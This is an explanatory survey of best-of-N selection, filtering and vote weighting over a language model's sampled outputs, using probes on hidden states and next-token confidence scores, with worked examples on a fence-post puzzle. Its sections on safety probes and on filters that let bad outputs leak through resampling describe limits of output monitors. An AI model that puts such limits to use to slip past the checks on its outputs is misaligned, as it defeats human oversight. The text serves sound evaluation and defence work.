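# Choosing among a language model's sampled outputs by its internal signals

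## What it means to select outputs by internal signals

A language model given the same question eight times will usually produce eight different answers, some better than others. In best-of-N sampling, a system draws N outputs (the candidate pool) from one model for one prompt, a rule called the selector scores each output, and the user gets the one with the best score. The score usually comes from an external judge, a second model that reads the text of each candidate. One common kind of judge is the reward model, which *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* (2026) describes as a language model that outputs a single score instead of text.

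A selector can also work without a second model by using internal quantities from the model that wrote the candidates. These can be the probabilities the model gave to its own words or the intermediate values it computed while producing them. Such a quantity is called a white-box signal.

### Why one prompt gives many outputs

A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. At each step it assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary. After "The meeting is on" it might give "Monday" 0.4 and "Tuesday" 0.3, and spread the rest over thousands of others. Sampling means drawing the next token at random using these probabilities. The model adds the drawn token to the text and repeats the computation, so an early draw changes the probabilities of all later tokens. A setting called temperature controls how strongly the draw favours the most likely tokens, and at zero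 the system always picks the most likely one.

Even at temperature zero, which in theory gives the same text every time, a model's output usually varies between runs. Thinking Machines' *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that 1,000 completions of "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from a large Qwen model at temperature zero included 80 distinct texts. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the next token, 992 continued towards "Queens, New York" and 8 towards "New York City". This happens because a server handles many users' requests in batches, and the batch size affects the order in which the chip adds numbers. Rounding makes the result depend on that order. *Understanding and Mitigating Numerical Sources of Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* reports that in reasoning models, such rounding differences in early tokens can grow into different chains of thought.

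Best-of-N systems set the temperature well above zero rather than depend on accidents of this sort. *Q-Probe* (Li, Jelassi and colleagues, 2024), an early selector of this type, used 0.8 in its coding experiments, and *Mining Intrinsic Rewards from LLM Hidden States for Efficient Best-of-N Sampling* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2025) used 1.0.

### Activations and probes

A model passes each token through a stack of layers before it arrives at those probabilities. Every layer produces a vector (a list of numbers) for each token, and these vectors are called activations, or hidden states. *The cognitive companion* (2026) reports that Gemma 4 E4B, a small Google model, has 42 layers that each produce 2,560 numbers per token. Together, the layers produce about 107,000 numbers for each token, which a reader sees only as a word or part of a word.

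A probe is a small classifier that takes activations as input and predicts some property of the output, such as whether an answer is correct. To train one, a developer samples answers to many questions, labels each answer 1 or 0, and stores the activations that the model computed while writing it. The developer then reduces these to one vector h per answer and fits

score = σ(w · h + b)

where w is a list of weights as long as h, b is a constant, and σ squashes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts w and b until the scores lie as close as possible to the labels. The language model itself stays frozen. A probe of this linear form is tiny: Li and colleagues' has 4,096 dimensions and takes a few seconds to train. Guo and colleagues used 6,000 questions with eight sampled answers each for every dataset.

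A probe's test results can be inflated if answers to the same question appear in both its training and test sets, because those answers resemble each other. Kirin (2026) reports in *Operational Proto-Introspection in Looped Language Models* that this overlap inflated results in earlier work on the same model, and now keeps all answers to a question in either the training set or the test set.

### One prompt through the pipeline

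Suppose we ask a model how many posts a straight 48-metre fence has if there is one every 6 metres, including one at each end. The right answer is 9. A model that divides 48 by 6 without adding one for the last post will answer 8.

The system samples eight answers. As the model writes each one, the serving software passes the activations of one layer to a probe, which scores every token. When the answer ends, the software averages the token scores. This scoring doesn't require a second model. *SingProbe Technical Report* (2026) describes a working version of this step for safety, which streams a score from the hidden states during generation without an additional pass through the model. The numbers below are invented.

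| Sample | Answer | Score |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 8 | 0.62 |
| 2 | 9 | 0.71 |
| 3 | 8 | 0.35 |
| 4 | 9 | 0.88 |
| 5 | 8 | 0.40 |
| 6 | 10 | 0.22 |
| 7 | 9 | 0.55 |
| 8 | 8 | 0.30 |

The selector returns sample 4, and the user never sees the other seven. This process does not use the right answer. Labels were used only earlier, to train the probe.

The builder of such a system has to decide which internal signal to read, at which layer and tokens to read it, how to combine the token scores into one number, and how to use that number.

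### Four uses of the same score

*Selecting* takes the candidate with the highest score. Only the candidates' ranking matters, and the system always returns one, even if none is good. Li and colleagues use a softer version that draws a candidate at random, with higher-scoring candidates more likely to be drawn. As they reduce the randomness, this approaches always taking the highest-scoring candidate.

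*Filtering* compares each output with a fixed threshold. If an output fails, the system resamples, refuses or escalates. Because the threshold is fixed, a filter needs scores that are comparable across prompts, which a selector does not. With a threshold of 0.6 and a rule of accepting the first output that passes, the fence system would stop at sample 1 and return 8, the wrong answer, without generating the other seven samples. The method in *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* (2026) combines filtering with selection. At each step, it draws several candidate continuations and keeps the first whose predicted safety clears the threshold. If none does, it uses the highest-scoring one.

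*Weighting votes* works when outputs end in short answers that a program can compare. A plain majority vote on the fence puzzle gives 8, by four votes to three. *Deep Think with Confidence* (Fu, Wang and colleagues, 2025) instead weights each output's vote in proportion to its score. With the invented scores, the three 9s total 2.14 and the four 8s total 1.67, so the correct answer, 9, wins. The paper's method, DeepConf, calculates scores from token probabilities. It also discards low-scoring outputs before the vote, and in one mode stops them partway through generation.

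*Training on the score* changes the model's weights, unlike selecting outputs, filtering them or weighting their votes. In *Features as Rewards*, Prasad, Watts and colleagues (2026) used probes to grade a Gemma model's attempts to retract or correct its own doubtful claims, then trained the model by reinforcement learning to earn higher grades. The full system, which also monitored the output and used the same probes to pick the best of 32 attempts, cut hallucinations by 58%. Only 10 of those 58 points came from the trained model being less prone to hallucinate.

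### Measuring a score

The usual measure is AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the probability that a score ranks a random positive example above a random negative one. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. The fence pool has three correct and five wrong answers, so there are fifteen pairs of one correct and one wrong answer. The score orders every pair correctly except samples 7 and 1, so the AUROC is 14/15, or about 0.93.

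That figure compares answers to one question. Researchers often calculate AUROC over answers to many questions at once, and a score can then get a high AUROC just by separating hard questions from easy ones. *HARISSA* (2026) reports that a classifier given only the text of the question reached 0.74 on BBH, a set of difficult reasoning tasks, though only 0.53 on the medical questions of MedQA. Such a classifier gives every candidate answer to a question the same score, so it cannot choose among them. Within-question AUROC, computed separately for each prompt, is therefore the fairer test of a selector.

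Evaluating a filter also requires its true positive rate, the share of bad outputs it flags, and its false positive rate, the share of good outputs it flags. At a threshold of 0.6, the fence filter flags four of the five wrong answers (80%) and one of the three right ones (33%). At 0.65, it flags all five wrong answers and one right one. At 0.5, it flags no right answers but misses sample 1.

AUROC averages over all thresholds, most of which produce too many false positives for practical use. Even at a false positive rate of 1%, a service that handles a million harmless requests a day turns away 10,000 of them. Cunningham, Peng and colleagues, in *Cost-Effective Constitutional Classifiers via Representation Re-use*, consider ordinary AUROC unreliable at low false positive rates. In their work on Anthropic's models, they used a variant that covers only false positive rates between 0.1% and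 10%, on a logarithmic scale.

### What to read, and where

Token probabilities are the simplest signal to read, and a score built on them, like DeepConf's, needs no training. Activations hold more information, but using them usually means choosing a layer. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, use one from the middle of the network. Li and colleagues use the 26th layer of a coding model. *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning* (2026) finds that the error signal peaks in the upper third of the network in every model family it covers. Guo and colleagues' selector, SWIFT, avoids the choice by reading all layers.

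Before the model starts to write, its hidden state reflects only the question, as *HARISSA* points out. All eight fence answers therefore share that state. It can help a system decide whether to attempt a question or how many samples to draw, but a selector has to use internal signals from the tokens of each answer.

A probe gives a thousand-token answer a thousand scores, and the way they are combined can determine whether the probe works. If a harm probe gives 998 tokens a score of 0.1 and two neighbouring tokens 0.9, the mean is 0.102, so the two high scores barely affect it. An exponential moving average, in which each new value is half the current token's score and half the previous average, rises from 0.1 to 0.5 and then to its maximum of 0.7, which becomes the score for the whole text. Cunningham and colleagues compared these two rules on prompts that sought information about biological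 weapons. They trained both probes in the same way and changed only the combining rule at test time. The probe using the mean did worse than the smallest dedicated classifier in the study, while the probe using the moving average performed between classifiers that need about 2% and 9% as much compute as the guarded model. For long reasoning, Fu and colleagues similarly score an output by the model's confidence in its least confident stretch or its last 2,048 tokens, since a good average can hide one bad step.

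### Reasons for reading internals, and the limits

The strongest reason to select outputs by internal signals is that reading them takes little extra computation. The model has already computed its activations, so a linear probe adds little more than one multiplication per number read. Cunningham and colleagues estimate that a probe adds about 0.1% to the model's own computation, an illustrative figure because the real architecture is confidential. Running Claude 3.5 Haiku as a separate filter for Claude 3.5 Sonnet adds about 25%. Kramár and colleagues, at Google DeepMind, used probes to match prompted Gemini classifiers at detecting requests for help with cyberattacks, at less than a ten-thousandth of the cost, and their findings informed probes that now run in Gemini. Both teams scored prompts, though, not candidate outputs. In best-of-N, probes reduce only the computation spent on judging,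 and the model still has to generate every candidate. Fu and colleagues calculate that raising Qwen3-8B's score on a mathematics competition from 68% to 82% by plain majority voting takes 511 extra attempts per question and 100 million extra tokens.

A second reason is that activations may carry information that the text lacks. In *Hidden Error Awareness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, a probe on the first reasoning step predicts whether the final answer will be correct with an AUROC of 0.787, almost as well as a probe on the full reasoning. The paper compares this probe with a classifier built on word frequencies in the same step, which is a weak baseline. Stronger text-based baselines narrow or close the gap. Kirin found that a language model fine-tuned on the same opening tokens predicted success about as well as the probe, and *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?* (2026)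 reports that in ordinary generation, ten simple features of the visible answer match or beat probes on hidden states.

Models that grade text are influenced by its appearance. Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, gave five language models pairs of answers with identical content, one in markdown and one in plain prose. Four of the five strongly preferred the markdown. On a subsample of 30 pairs, those four chose it 73% to 97% of the time, compared with 57% for two human annotators. Three judges leaned towards longer answers, one leaned towards shorter ones, and one was close to neutral. *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?* notes that reward models also favour length. Probes avoid these biases only in part. Activations encode a text's length and formatting, so a probe can rely on the same cues, and a probe trained on a judge's labels will tend to reproduce the judge's biases. Prasad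 and colleagues, for instance, used labels from Gemini 2.5 Pro, produced in part with web search.

Two practical limits weigh against these reasons. The first is access. Someone who rents a model through an interface that returns only text cannot build any of this, and *Agentic Test-Time Scaling for WebAgents* (2026) raises that objection even against DeepConf, which needs only token probabilities. Li and colleagues' probe can work with partial access, using the embeddings (summary vectors of a text) that some providers sell, but there it improved on the base model by only 3%, compared with 17% for a model whose layers they could read. Guo and colleagues conclude that the method suits the companies that run the models better than their customers.

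The second limit is that a probe generally works only on the model it was fitted on. The weights w apply to specific positions in that model's vectors, and the same positions hold different information in another model, so each new model needs its own labelled outputs and its own fit. Closely related models can be an exception. Kirin's probes for ranking answers worked across checkpoints of one model family without retraining, and Prasad and colleagues could use probes fitted on the original Gemma on the version they had trained from it.

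## How selection and filtering change what is returned

Even with a good score, selection returns a good answer only if the pool of sampled outputs contains one and the rule that turns scores into a choice selects it.

### The ceiling set by the pool

A selector can only return something the model has sampled. If each candidate for a prompt is bad with probability p, independently of the others, then all N are bad with probability p^N. The chance that the pool holds at least one good candidate is therefore

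oracle accuracy = 1 − p^N

Researchers also call this figure pass@N or coverage, and it is the success rate of a perfect selector. With p = 0.2, it is 96% for two candidates and 99.2% for three.

The formula applies to one prompt at a time. Putting a test set's average p into it gives forecasts that are much too high. *Sample, Mix, or Verify?* (Iyengar, 2026) shows this on 128 competition mathematics problems from the MATH dataset. Llama-3-8B-Instruct answers correctly on 27% of tries, averaged across the problems. If every problem were equally hard, ten tries would produce a correct answer to 96% of them (1 − 0.73^10). Applying the formula to each problem separately gives an average of 61%, because the model almost never solves 44 of the 128.

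Extra samples help mainly on prompts of medium difficulty. If one try succeeds with probability q, the chance that try k + 1 is the first to succeed is q(1 − q)^k. *Give Up to Get More* (Bae, 2026) uses this expression to divide a budget of tries among many prompts. An eighth try raises the chance of at least one success by 4.8 percentage points at q = 0.1, but by only 0.9 points at q = 0.01 and 0.4 points at q = 0.5, where an earlier try has nearly always succeeded.

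Selectors return a correct solution much less often than the samples contain one. In *HSRM*, Li and Zhu (2026) trained a small network to rank candidates by the generating model's hidden states. With eight samples per problem from Llama-3.1-8B on MATH-500, the samples included a correct solution for 87.1% of problems, but the selector returned one for only 56.8%. Selection is hard partly because correct solutions are often rare among the samples. *Large Language Monkeys* (2024), which drew 10,000 samples per problem, found many problems that the model could solve but rarely did.

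### Turning scores into a choice

Choosing the candidate with the highest score succeeds exactly when the top-scoring good candidate scores higher than the top-scoring bad one. *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?* (2025) proves a score that ranks every output correctly is always optimal for this rule.

A builder who has scored one large pool can work out how the rule would do with smaller ones. *V-STaR* (2024) gives the method. Sort the N candidates from best score to worst and number them from 0. Among all subsets of size k, candidate i has the top score in a share

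C(N − i − 1, k − 1) / C(N, k)

where C(a, b) is the number of ways to choose b items from a. Adding up these shares for the correct candidates gives the accuracy of best-of-k. In the fence puzzle from the previous section, the three right answers had the first, second and fourth highest scores among eight, which gives:

| Pool size k | Highest score is right | Pool holds a right answer |
|---|---|---|
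| 1 | 37.5% | 37.5% |
| 2 | 60.7% | 64.3% |
| 4 | 84.3% | 92.9% |
| 8 | 100% | 100% |

**Softmax sampling.** Here the system draws a candidate at random, and candidate i, with score s_i, comes up with probability

exp(s_i / λ) / Σ_j exp(s_j / λ)

In *Soft Best-of-n Sampling for Model Alignment* (2025), the selection rule approaches picking the highest-scoring sample as λ approaches zero, and picking uniformly at random as λ grows. With λ = 0.1, the fence system would return sample 4 about 76% of the time and some right answer 93% of the time. With λ = 1, it would return a right answer only 46% of the time, not much better than the 37.5% of a random pick, because the scores span just 0.22 to 0.88. The result depends on the gaps between scores, so the builder has to fit λ to the scale of the score. Compared with always picking the highest score, soft sampling keeps the outputs closer to what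 the model would normally produce, which can limit over-optimisation, the fall in true quality when a system maximises a flawed score too hard.

In weighted voting, where each candidate's vote counts in proportion to its score, a wrong answer can win even when the score ranks every right response above every wrong one. *Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (Zhou, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) gives an example with five responses to one question. Four give the same wrong answer and score 1 each, and the fifth gives the right answer and scores 2. The wrong answer wins the vote by 4 to 2, whereas choosing the highest-scoring response would have returned the right answer. Raising the right response's score from 2 to 5 would reverse the vote without changing the ranking.

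With voting, one freak score rarely decides the result. Suppose sample 6 of the fence pool, the only one to answer 10, had scored 0.95. The highest-score rule would return 10, but the vote would return the correct answer, 9, with a total of 2.14, against 1.67 for 8 and 0.95 for 10. *Majority of the Bests* (Rakhsha, Madan and colleagues, 2025) combines the two rules. It draws thousands of small subsets from the pool, takes the top scorer of each, and returns the answer that wins most often. This did better than plain best-of-N in 25 of 30 combinations of benchmark, language model and reward model.

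**Threshold with resampling** is a filter that samples again after each rejection, up to some limit. If nothing passes, the system needs a fallback, such as refusing, escalating or returning the best-scoring reject. Because the system stops at the first output that passes, an easy prompt needs only one sample, whereas best-of-N always draws N. In experiments with Qwen and Llama models on mathematics problems, Dorner, Chen and colleagues (2025) found in *ROC-n-reroll* that this rule beats best-of-N for the same computation.

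### What two candidates gain

The effect of a score is easiest to calculate for a pool of two. Take one prompt, on which each candidate is bad with probability p, and let A be the within-question AUROC, here the chance that a good candidate for this prompt outscores a bad one. There are three cases:

- Both candidates are bad, with probability p². The selector returns a bad output whatever the scores are.
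- One is good and one is bad, with probability 2p(1 − p). The selector returns the bad one with probability 1 − A.
- Both are good, and so is the result.

Adding up the ways to fail gives

P(returned output is bad) = p² + 2p(1 − p)(1 − A)

When p = 0.2, a score with A = 0.9 cuts the share of bad outputs from 20% to 7.2%, while one with A = 0.6 cuts it only to 16.8%. A perfect score would still leave 4%, because both candidates are bad in that share of cases.

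The same formula can be written as p − p(1 − p)(2A − 1), where the subtracted term is the gain from selection. This gain is proportional to A − 0.5, so a score with A = 0.6 achieves a fifth of the gain of a perfect score, and one with A = 0.9 achieves four fifths. For a given A, selection removes the most bad outputs when p is one half, and almost none when p is close to 0 or 1.

### Larger pools test the top of the ranking

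With more than two candidates, AUROC no longer determines the result, because it averages over all pairs while the highest-score rule uses only the top of the ranking. Two invented scores show how much this can matter. Both have an AUROC of 0.8, and again 20% of candidates are bad.

Score X ranks a fifth of the bad outputs above every good one and the other bad outputs below every good one, so its errors are at the top of the ranking. Score Y ranks a fifth of the good outputs below every bad one and the other good outputs above every bad one, so its errors are at the bottom.

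| Candidates | Bad outputs returned with X | Bad outputs returned with Y |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 20% | 20% |
| 2 | 10.4% | 10.4% |
| 8 | 27.9% | 0.03% |

With X, each candidate has a 4% chance (0.2 × 0.2) of being a bad output that outscores every good one. Eight candidates include at least one such output 27.9% of the time, so the selector does worse than a random pick. With Y, the selector needs only one good output with a high score, and eight candidates nearly always include one.

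Dorner and colleagues prove that, for any given prompt, the shape of the score's ROC curve exactly determines the accuracy of both best-of-N and threshold resampling. The ROC curve plots the true positive rate against the false positive rate as the threshold moves. Iyengar shows that, as the pool grows very large, the success rate of choosing the highest-scoring output approaches the share of good outputs at the very top of the score range, which is zero for X.

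Scores as bad as X seem to be uncommon. In *Whether or Where?*, Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026) looked for this kind of failure in candidate pools from several domains, scored by learned reward models, and found it rarely and only in code generation. A plateau is the more familiar outcome. On one mathematics question that Rakhsha and colleagues examine, a small Qwen model is right 30% of the time, and best-of-N with a reward model stays below 80% even for large N. Across 500 mathematics questions, best-of-64 had a success rate between 10% and 90% on about 175, so repeating the procedure on one of those could easily give a different result. These tests used external judges, but the same arithmetic applies to a probe. A builder should still check the top of a new score's ranking at the pool size the system will use.

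### Why pooled AUROC misleads

As the previous section noted, a score can reach a high pooled AUROC just by separating easy questions from hard ones. Zhou and colleagues give an extreme example, with two questions and ten responses to each. The first question is easy: nine responses are correct, and all ten score 1. The second is hard: one response is correct, and all ten score 0. Pooling the responses gives ten correct and ten wrong ones, and so 100 pairs of one correct and one wrong response:

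- In 81 pairs, the correct response comes from the easy question and the wrong one from the hard question. The score orders these pairs properly.
- In 1 pair it is the other way round, and the score gets the order wrong.
- In 18 pairs, both responses come from the same question. They have equal scores, and each tie counts as half.

The pooled AUROC is (81 + 9)/100, or 0.9. Within each question it is 0.5, no better than guessing. If a builder put the pooled 0.9 into the formula above with p = 0.2, the forecast would be 7.2% bad outputs. The actual result would be 20%, the same as without a selector.

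In real test sets, an even larger share of pairs come from different questions. Zhou and colleagues calculated that they made up 99% of the pairs in their data. One confidence score based on token probabilities had a pooled AUROC of 0.799. It ordered 80.1% of the pairs from different questions correctly, but only 58.3% of those from the same question.

The gap is sometimes smaller. Iyengar reports 0.79 pooled and 0.75 within tasks for a language model that judges software patches. The model gives higher average scores on tasks where more attempts succeed, which raises the pooled figure a little. Pooling can still make the worse of two methods look better. *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings* (2026) compares this effect to Simpson's paradox, in which a trend within every group reverses when the groups are combined.

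Scores that take only a few values cause a related problem, because candidates can tie. *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail* (2026) describes a pool of four candidates in which the best has a true quality of 0.90. If the judge gives all four its top mark, the system has to pick at random, and the expected quality drops to about 0.74. The judge may still agree well with human ratings across prompts, because its scores can separate prompts with good answers from prompts with poor ones.

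Within-question AUROC is undefined for a pool in which every candidate is good or every candidate is bad, so researchers exclude such pools from the average. In Zhou and colleagues' data, this removed a third of the combinations of model and question (425 of 1,290). A selector can therefore have an excellent within-question AUROC but do little to reduce a service's failures, if most of them come from prompts on which every candidate is bad.

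### When every candidate is bad

A model that produces 20% bad outputs may fail on a fifth of its attempts at every prompt, or it may fail on every attempt at a fifth of the prompts and never on the others. A test that draws one output per prompt cannot distinguish the two cases, but selection can lower the failure rate only in the first. In the second, the candidates for each prompt are either all good or all bad, so the selector returns a bad output for 20% of prompts, however good its score is and however many candidates it chooses from.

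Most systems will fall somewhere in between. The table gives the share of bad outputs that a selector returns from two candidates.

| Source of the 20% bad outputs | A = 0.6 | A = 0.9 | Perfect score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails on 20% of attempts | 16.8% | 7.2% | 4.0% |
| Half from prompts that always fail, half spread evenly over the rest | 18.2% | 12.9% | 11.1% |
| All from prompts that always fail | 20% | 20% | 20% |

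In the bottom row, improving the score has no effect. A selector cannot help when a pool's solutions are all right or all wrong, and Li and Zhu leave such pools out of their training objective because they contain no pair of right and wrong solutions to rank.

To find out whether failures cluster on certain prompts, a developer can sample several outputs for each of a few hundred prompts, label them, and compare failure rates across prompts. If the failures do cluster, only a filter will reduce them, because it can decline to answer.

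### What a filter lets through

Take a filter with a true positive rate of 95% and a false positive rate of 1%. With p = 0.2, a thousand outputs include 200 bad ones, of which 10 pass. Of the 800 good ones, 792 pass. The share of bad outputs among those that pass is

10 / (10 + 792) ≈ 1.2%

This result depends heavily on p, because when there are fewer good outputs, the bad ones make up a larger share of those that pass. With the same filter, 4.8% of passed outputs are bad when half of all outputs are bad, 31% when nine in ten are bad, and 100% when all of them are. *Mining or Synthesis?* (2026) derives this relationship for mathematics solutions accepted by a verifier, showing that a larger share of them are wrong when the model is weaker at the problem.

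A filter also discards good outputs, which matters most when the system has no second try. Iyengar tested a patch judge on the output of a coding agent that resolves 32.5% of software issues in one attempt. Rejecting every patch that scored below 0.5 lowered the share of resolved issues to 25.1%, because the judge threw out working patches and nothing replaced them. The best policy in this test was no filter for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more. This holds if a wrong patch is no worse than a missing one. Where a bad output does real harm, a strict threshold can make sense even for a single attempt.

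Some filters check an unfinished output at every token, which gives them many chances to reject a good one. *Selective Safety Steering via Value-Filtered Decoding* proves a limit on how often this can happen. Suppose the score is exactly the probability that the finished output will be safe. For a prompt on which a share p of outputs is unsafe, the share of safe outputs whose score ever falls below a threshold c is then at most

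c/(1 − c) × p/(1 − p)

With p = 0.2 and c = 0.3, that is about 11%. A learned score only estimates this probability, so using one can break the guarantee. The method therefore also includes a way to choose the threshold using a separate set of safe outputs.

### Leakage through resampling

Once a filter has rejected an output, sampling again seems harmless, because the next candidate has to pass the same test. On a prompt for which every candidate is bad, however, each new sample is another chance for the filter to make a mistake. With a true positive rate of 95%, one bad candidate passes 5% of the time. If the scores are independent, the chance that at least one of eight passes is

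1 − 0.95^8 ≈ 34%

Applying this to the two ways of producing 20% bad outputs gives the following results, for a system that refuses when nothing passes:

| Source of the 20% bad outputs | Tries allowed | Prompts answered | Bad share of answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every prompt fails on 20% of attempts | 1 | 80.2% | 1.2% |
| Every prompt fails on 20% of attempts | up to 8 | nearly 100% | 1.2% |
| A fifth of prompts always fail | 1 | 80.2% | 1.2% |
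| A fifth of prompts always fail | up to 8 | 86.7% | 7.8% |

With one try, the two services look identical. With eight tries, the first answers almost every prompt with no loss of quality, while the second gives more than six times as many bad answers as it did with one. In the second service, resampling recovers the 1% of good outputs that the filter had wrongly flagged, which adds good answers for only 0.8% of all prompts, but it also adds bad answers for 5.7%. Since 96% of the outputs rejected by that service's filter come from prompts that always fail, the first rejection is a strong reason to stop resampling.

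The 34% is an upper estimate because outputs for the same prompt resemble each other, so a probe that catches the first bad one will probably catch the next. If the probe classified every candidate for a prompt the same way, resampling would not raise the rate above 5%. The true rate is between 5% and 34%, and a developer can measure it by running the whole loop, including resampling, on prompts that are known to fail.

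Stroebl, Kapoor and Narayanan (2024), in *The Limits of Inference Scaling Through Resampling*, observed this kind of leakage in code generation, where unit tests acted as the filter. They drew 200 programs for each task in the HumanEval benchmark and accepted the first to pass the benchmark's own tests. They then used a much larger set of tests to check whether the accepted programs were correct. Tasks that needed many attempts tended to be harder, and the programs that passed were more often wrong. The researchers gave a correct program a value of 1 and tried several penalties for a wrong one. Even with no penalty for computation, the best number of attempts was often below ten. For weak models and high penalties it was zero, so the model was not worth using.

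Resampling until something passes also concentrates computation on the prompts with the lowest scores, including some that the model has no real chance of solving. In Bae's survey of 221 papers on dividing computation among prompts, at least 13 give the hardest prompts the most attempts. On test sets that the model mostly fails, the best published rule of this type achieved at most 13% of the gain from an ideal division. Favouring prompts that a related model had solved before worked better when the check on the answers was reliable, raising the share of solved problems on the hardest set from 14% to 27%. That gain almost disappeared once the check accepted 5% of wrong answers, which is also the error rate of the filter in this example.

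The fallback matters most for prompts on which every candidate is bad. If the system returns the highest-scoring candidate when the filter rejects all eight, all of these prompts end in a bad output, and the filter only adds delay. If it refuses or escalates instead, at most 34% of them do. Returning the highest-scoring candidate suits tasks where a poor answer is better than none, but it removes the filter's protection where a bad output does harm.

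## Confidence scores from next-token probabilities

Ranking candidates takes the least compute when the score is calculated from the model's next-token probabilities. Such a score is usually called confidence or certainty, and it is based on the premise that these probabilities are more concentrated when the model writes a right answer than when it writes a wrong one.

### Scoring a single token

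The simplest score uses only the tokens that the model drew:

mean log-probability = (1/n) Σ ln p(yᵢ)

Here n is the length of the answer and p(yᵢ) is the probability the model gave to its i-th token. A three-token answer with probabilities 0.9, 0.5 and 0.8 scores −0.34. Scores closer to zero mean more confidence. Perplexity, a standard measure in language modelling, is the exponential of the negated score (1.41 in this example), so it ranks candidates identically.

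Other scores also take in the tokens that the model could have drawn but didn't. If p_j is the probability of token j in a vocabulary of V tokens, then

entropy = −Σ p_j ln p_j

Entropy is zero when one token has all the probability and highest when every token is equally likely, so a selector prefers low values.

Kang, Zhao and Song (2025), in *Scalable Best-of-N Selection for Large Language Models via Self-Certainty*, proposed a score that measures how far the distribution is from uniform:

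self-certainty = −(1/V) Σ ln(V · p_j)

This is zero for a uniform distribution and grows as the distribution becomes more peaked. Serving software often returns only the most likely tokens, so DeepConf, the voting method from the first section, uses a top-K version that covers just those:

top-K confidence = −(1/K) Σ ln p_j, summed over the K most likely tokens

Fu and colleagues set K to 20 in their code. A peaked distribution gets a high score because it leaves very little probability for the runners-up, so their logarithms are large and negative, and the minus sign makes them positive. Zhou and colleagues add the logit gap, which is ln p of the most likely token minus ln p of the twentieth.

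These scores can disagree. Suppose a model solving the fence puzzle has a vocabulary of four tokens, "9", "8", "10" and "7". It gives them probabilities of 0.85, 0.05, 0.05 and 0.05 at position A, and 0.60, 0.38, 0.01 and 0.01 at position B. It samples "9" at both positions.

| Score | A | B | More confident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Log-probability of "9" | −0.16 | −0.51 | A |
| Entropy | 0.59 | 0.77 | A |
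| Top-K confidence, K = 2 | 1.58 | 0.74 | A |
| Self-certainty | 0.90 | 1.29 | B |
| Logit gap, first to fourth token | 2.83 | 4.09 | B |

At B the model assigns nearly equal probabilities to 9 and 8, yet self-certainty is higher there because the model gives almost no probability to 10 and 7. Self-certainty weights every token in the vocabulary equally, so very unlikely tokens dominate it, whereas they barely affect entropy, which weights each token by its own probability.

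### From tokens to a whole response

Kang and colleagues score a response by averaging the confidence scores of all its tokens. Fu and colleagues also try the two local rules from the first section, which use only the least confident stretch or the tail (the last 2,048 tokens). For the least confident stretch, they average confidence over a sliding window of about 2,000 tokens and use either the lowest window's average or the mean of the lowest tenth of the windows.

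Fu and colleagues compared these rules on 23 combinations of model and benchmark, with 512 responses per question. A plain majority vote averaged 83.0% accuracy. Keeping the most confident tenth of responses before a weighted vote gave 83.9% with the overall mean, 84.4% with the lowest window and 84.5% with the tail. Scoring each response on only its first tenth gave 81.9%, which is worse than the plain majority vote.

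Weighting the votes by confidence without discarding any responses barely changed accuracy (83.0% to 83.2%), probably because confidence differs proportionally little between responses to the same question, which makes the weights nearly equal. DeepConf's gains in accuracy therefore come almost entirely from discarding responses.

### Self-certainty as a selector

Kang and colleagues drew up to 64 answers per question from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows accuracy at the largest pool size for each benchmark. In CRUXEval, the model predicts the output of short Python programs, and the other three benchmarks contain mathematics problems. The baseline is the first response from which a program could extract an answer.

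| Benchmark | N | First valid answer | Highest self-certainty | Majority vote | Ranked vote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench-Math | 32 | 17.7% | 22.0% | 26.3% | 26.7% |
| GSM8K | 64 | 82.1% | 88.9% | 91.0% | 91.0% |
| MATH | 64 | 49.1% | 56.7% | 63.4% | 64.1% |
| CRUXEval | 64 | 42.9% | 45.8% | 50.4% | 50.9% |

Returning the most self-certain answer beat the baseline on every benchmark and lost to a plain majority vote on every benchmark. The last column combines the two. It ranks the N answers by self-certainty and gives the answer at rank r a vote of

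(N − r + 1)^p

With p = 0 this is an ordinary majority vote, and with a very large p the top-ranked answer always wins. The table uses p = 1.2, which gives the top-ranked of 64 answers about 147 votes and the last-ranked answer one vote. The gain over an ordinary majority vote is at most 0.7 points, and the best p varied with the pool size and the benchmark.

Self-certainty is more useful for tasks such as code generation, where voting is impossible because nearly every program is different. On LiveCodeBench, it beat greedy decoding (always taking the most likely token) for both Llama-3.1-8B and a 32-billion-parameter Qwen coding model, and it improved as the number of samples grew.

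Self-certainty also avoided two faults of the older scores. On LiveBench-Math, the other measures favoured longer responses, while self-certainty was nearly independent of length. On the harder MATH problems, perplexity favoured responses that never reached an answer. Some of these had started repeating themselves, and repeated text is easy to predict.

### DeepConf and its savings

Fu and colleagues tested DeepConf on five open-weight reasoning models with 8 to 120 billion parameters. Four of the five benchmarks were mathematics competitions, including the American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME), and the fifth was GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level science questions. They generated 4,096 responses per question and repeatedly drew sets of 512 from them.

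The method has two modes. The offline mode generates all 512 responses in full, keeps the most confident 10% or 90%, and takes a weighted vote. With OpenAI's GPT-OSS-120B on AIME 2025, keeping the top 10% by tail confidence reached 99.9% accuracy, compared with 97.0% for a majority vote and 91.8% for a single response.

The online mode saves tokens in three steps:

1. It completes 16 responses and sets a threshold that the most confident tenth of them would pass.
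2. It generates further responses and stops any whose current window falls below the threshold.
3. It ends sampling once one answer holds 95% of the vote weight, or at 512 responses.

On the same model and benchmark, this mode scored 97.9% and used 84.7% fewer tokens than a 512-response vote. The 99.9% and the 84.7% come from different modes, though people often quote them together.

The confidence threshold accounts for only part of the reduction in tokens. For Qwen3-32B on AIME 2024, a full vote used 200 million tokens. Cutting off low-confidence responses lowered that to 140 million, and stopping when the votes agreed lowered it to 66 million. A majority vote with no confidence score can use a similar stopping rule.

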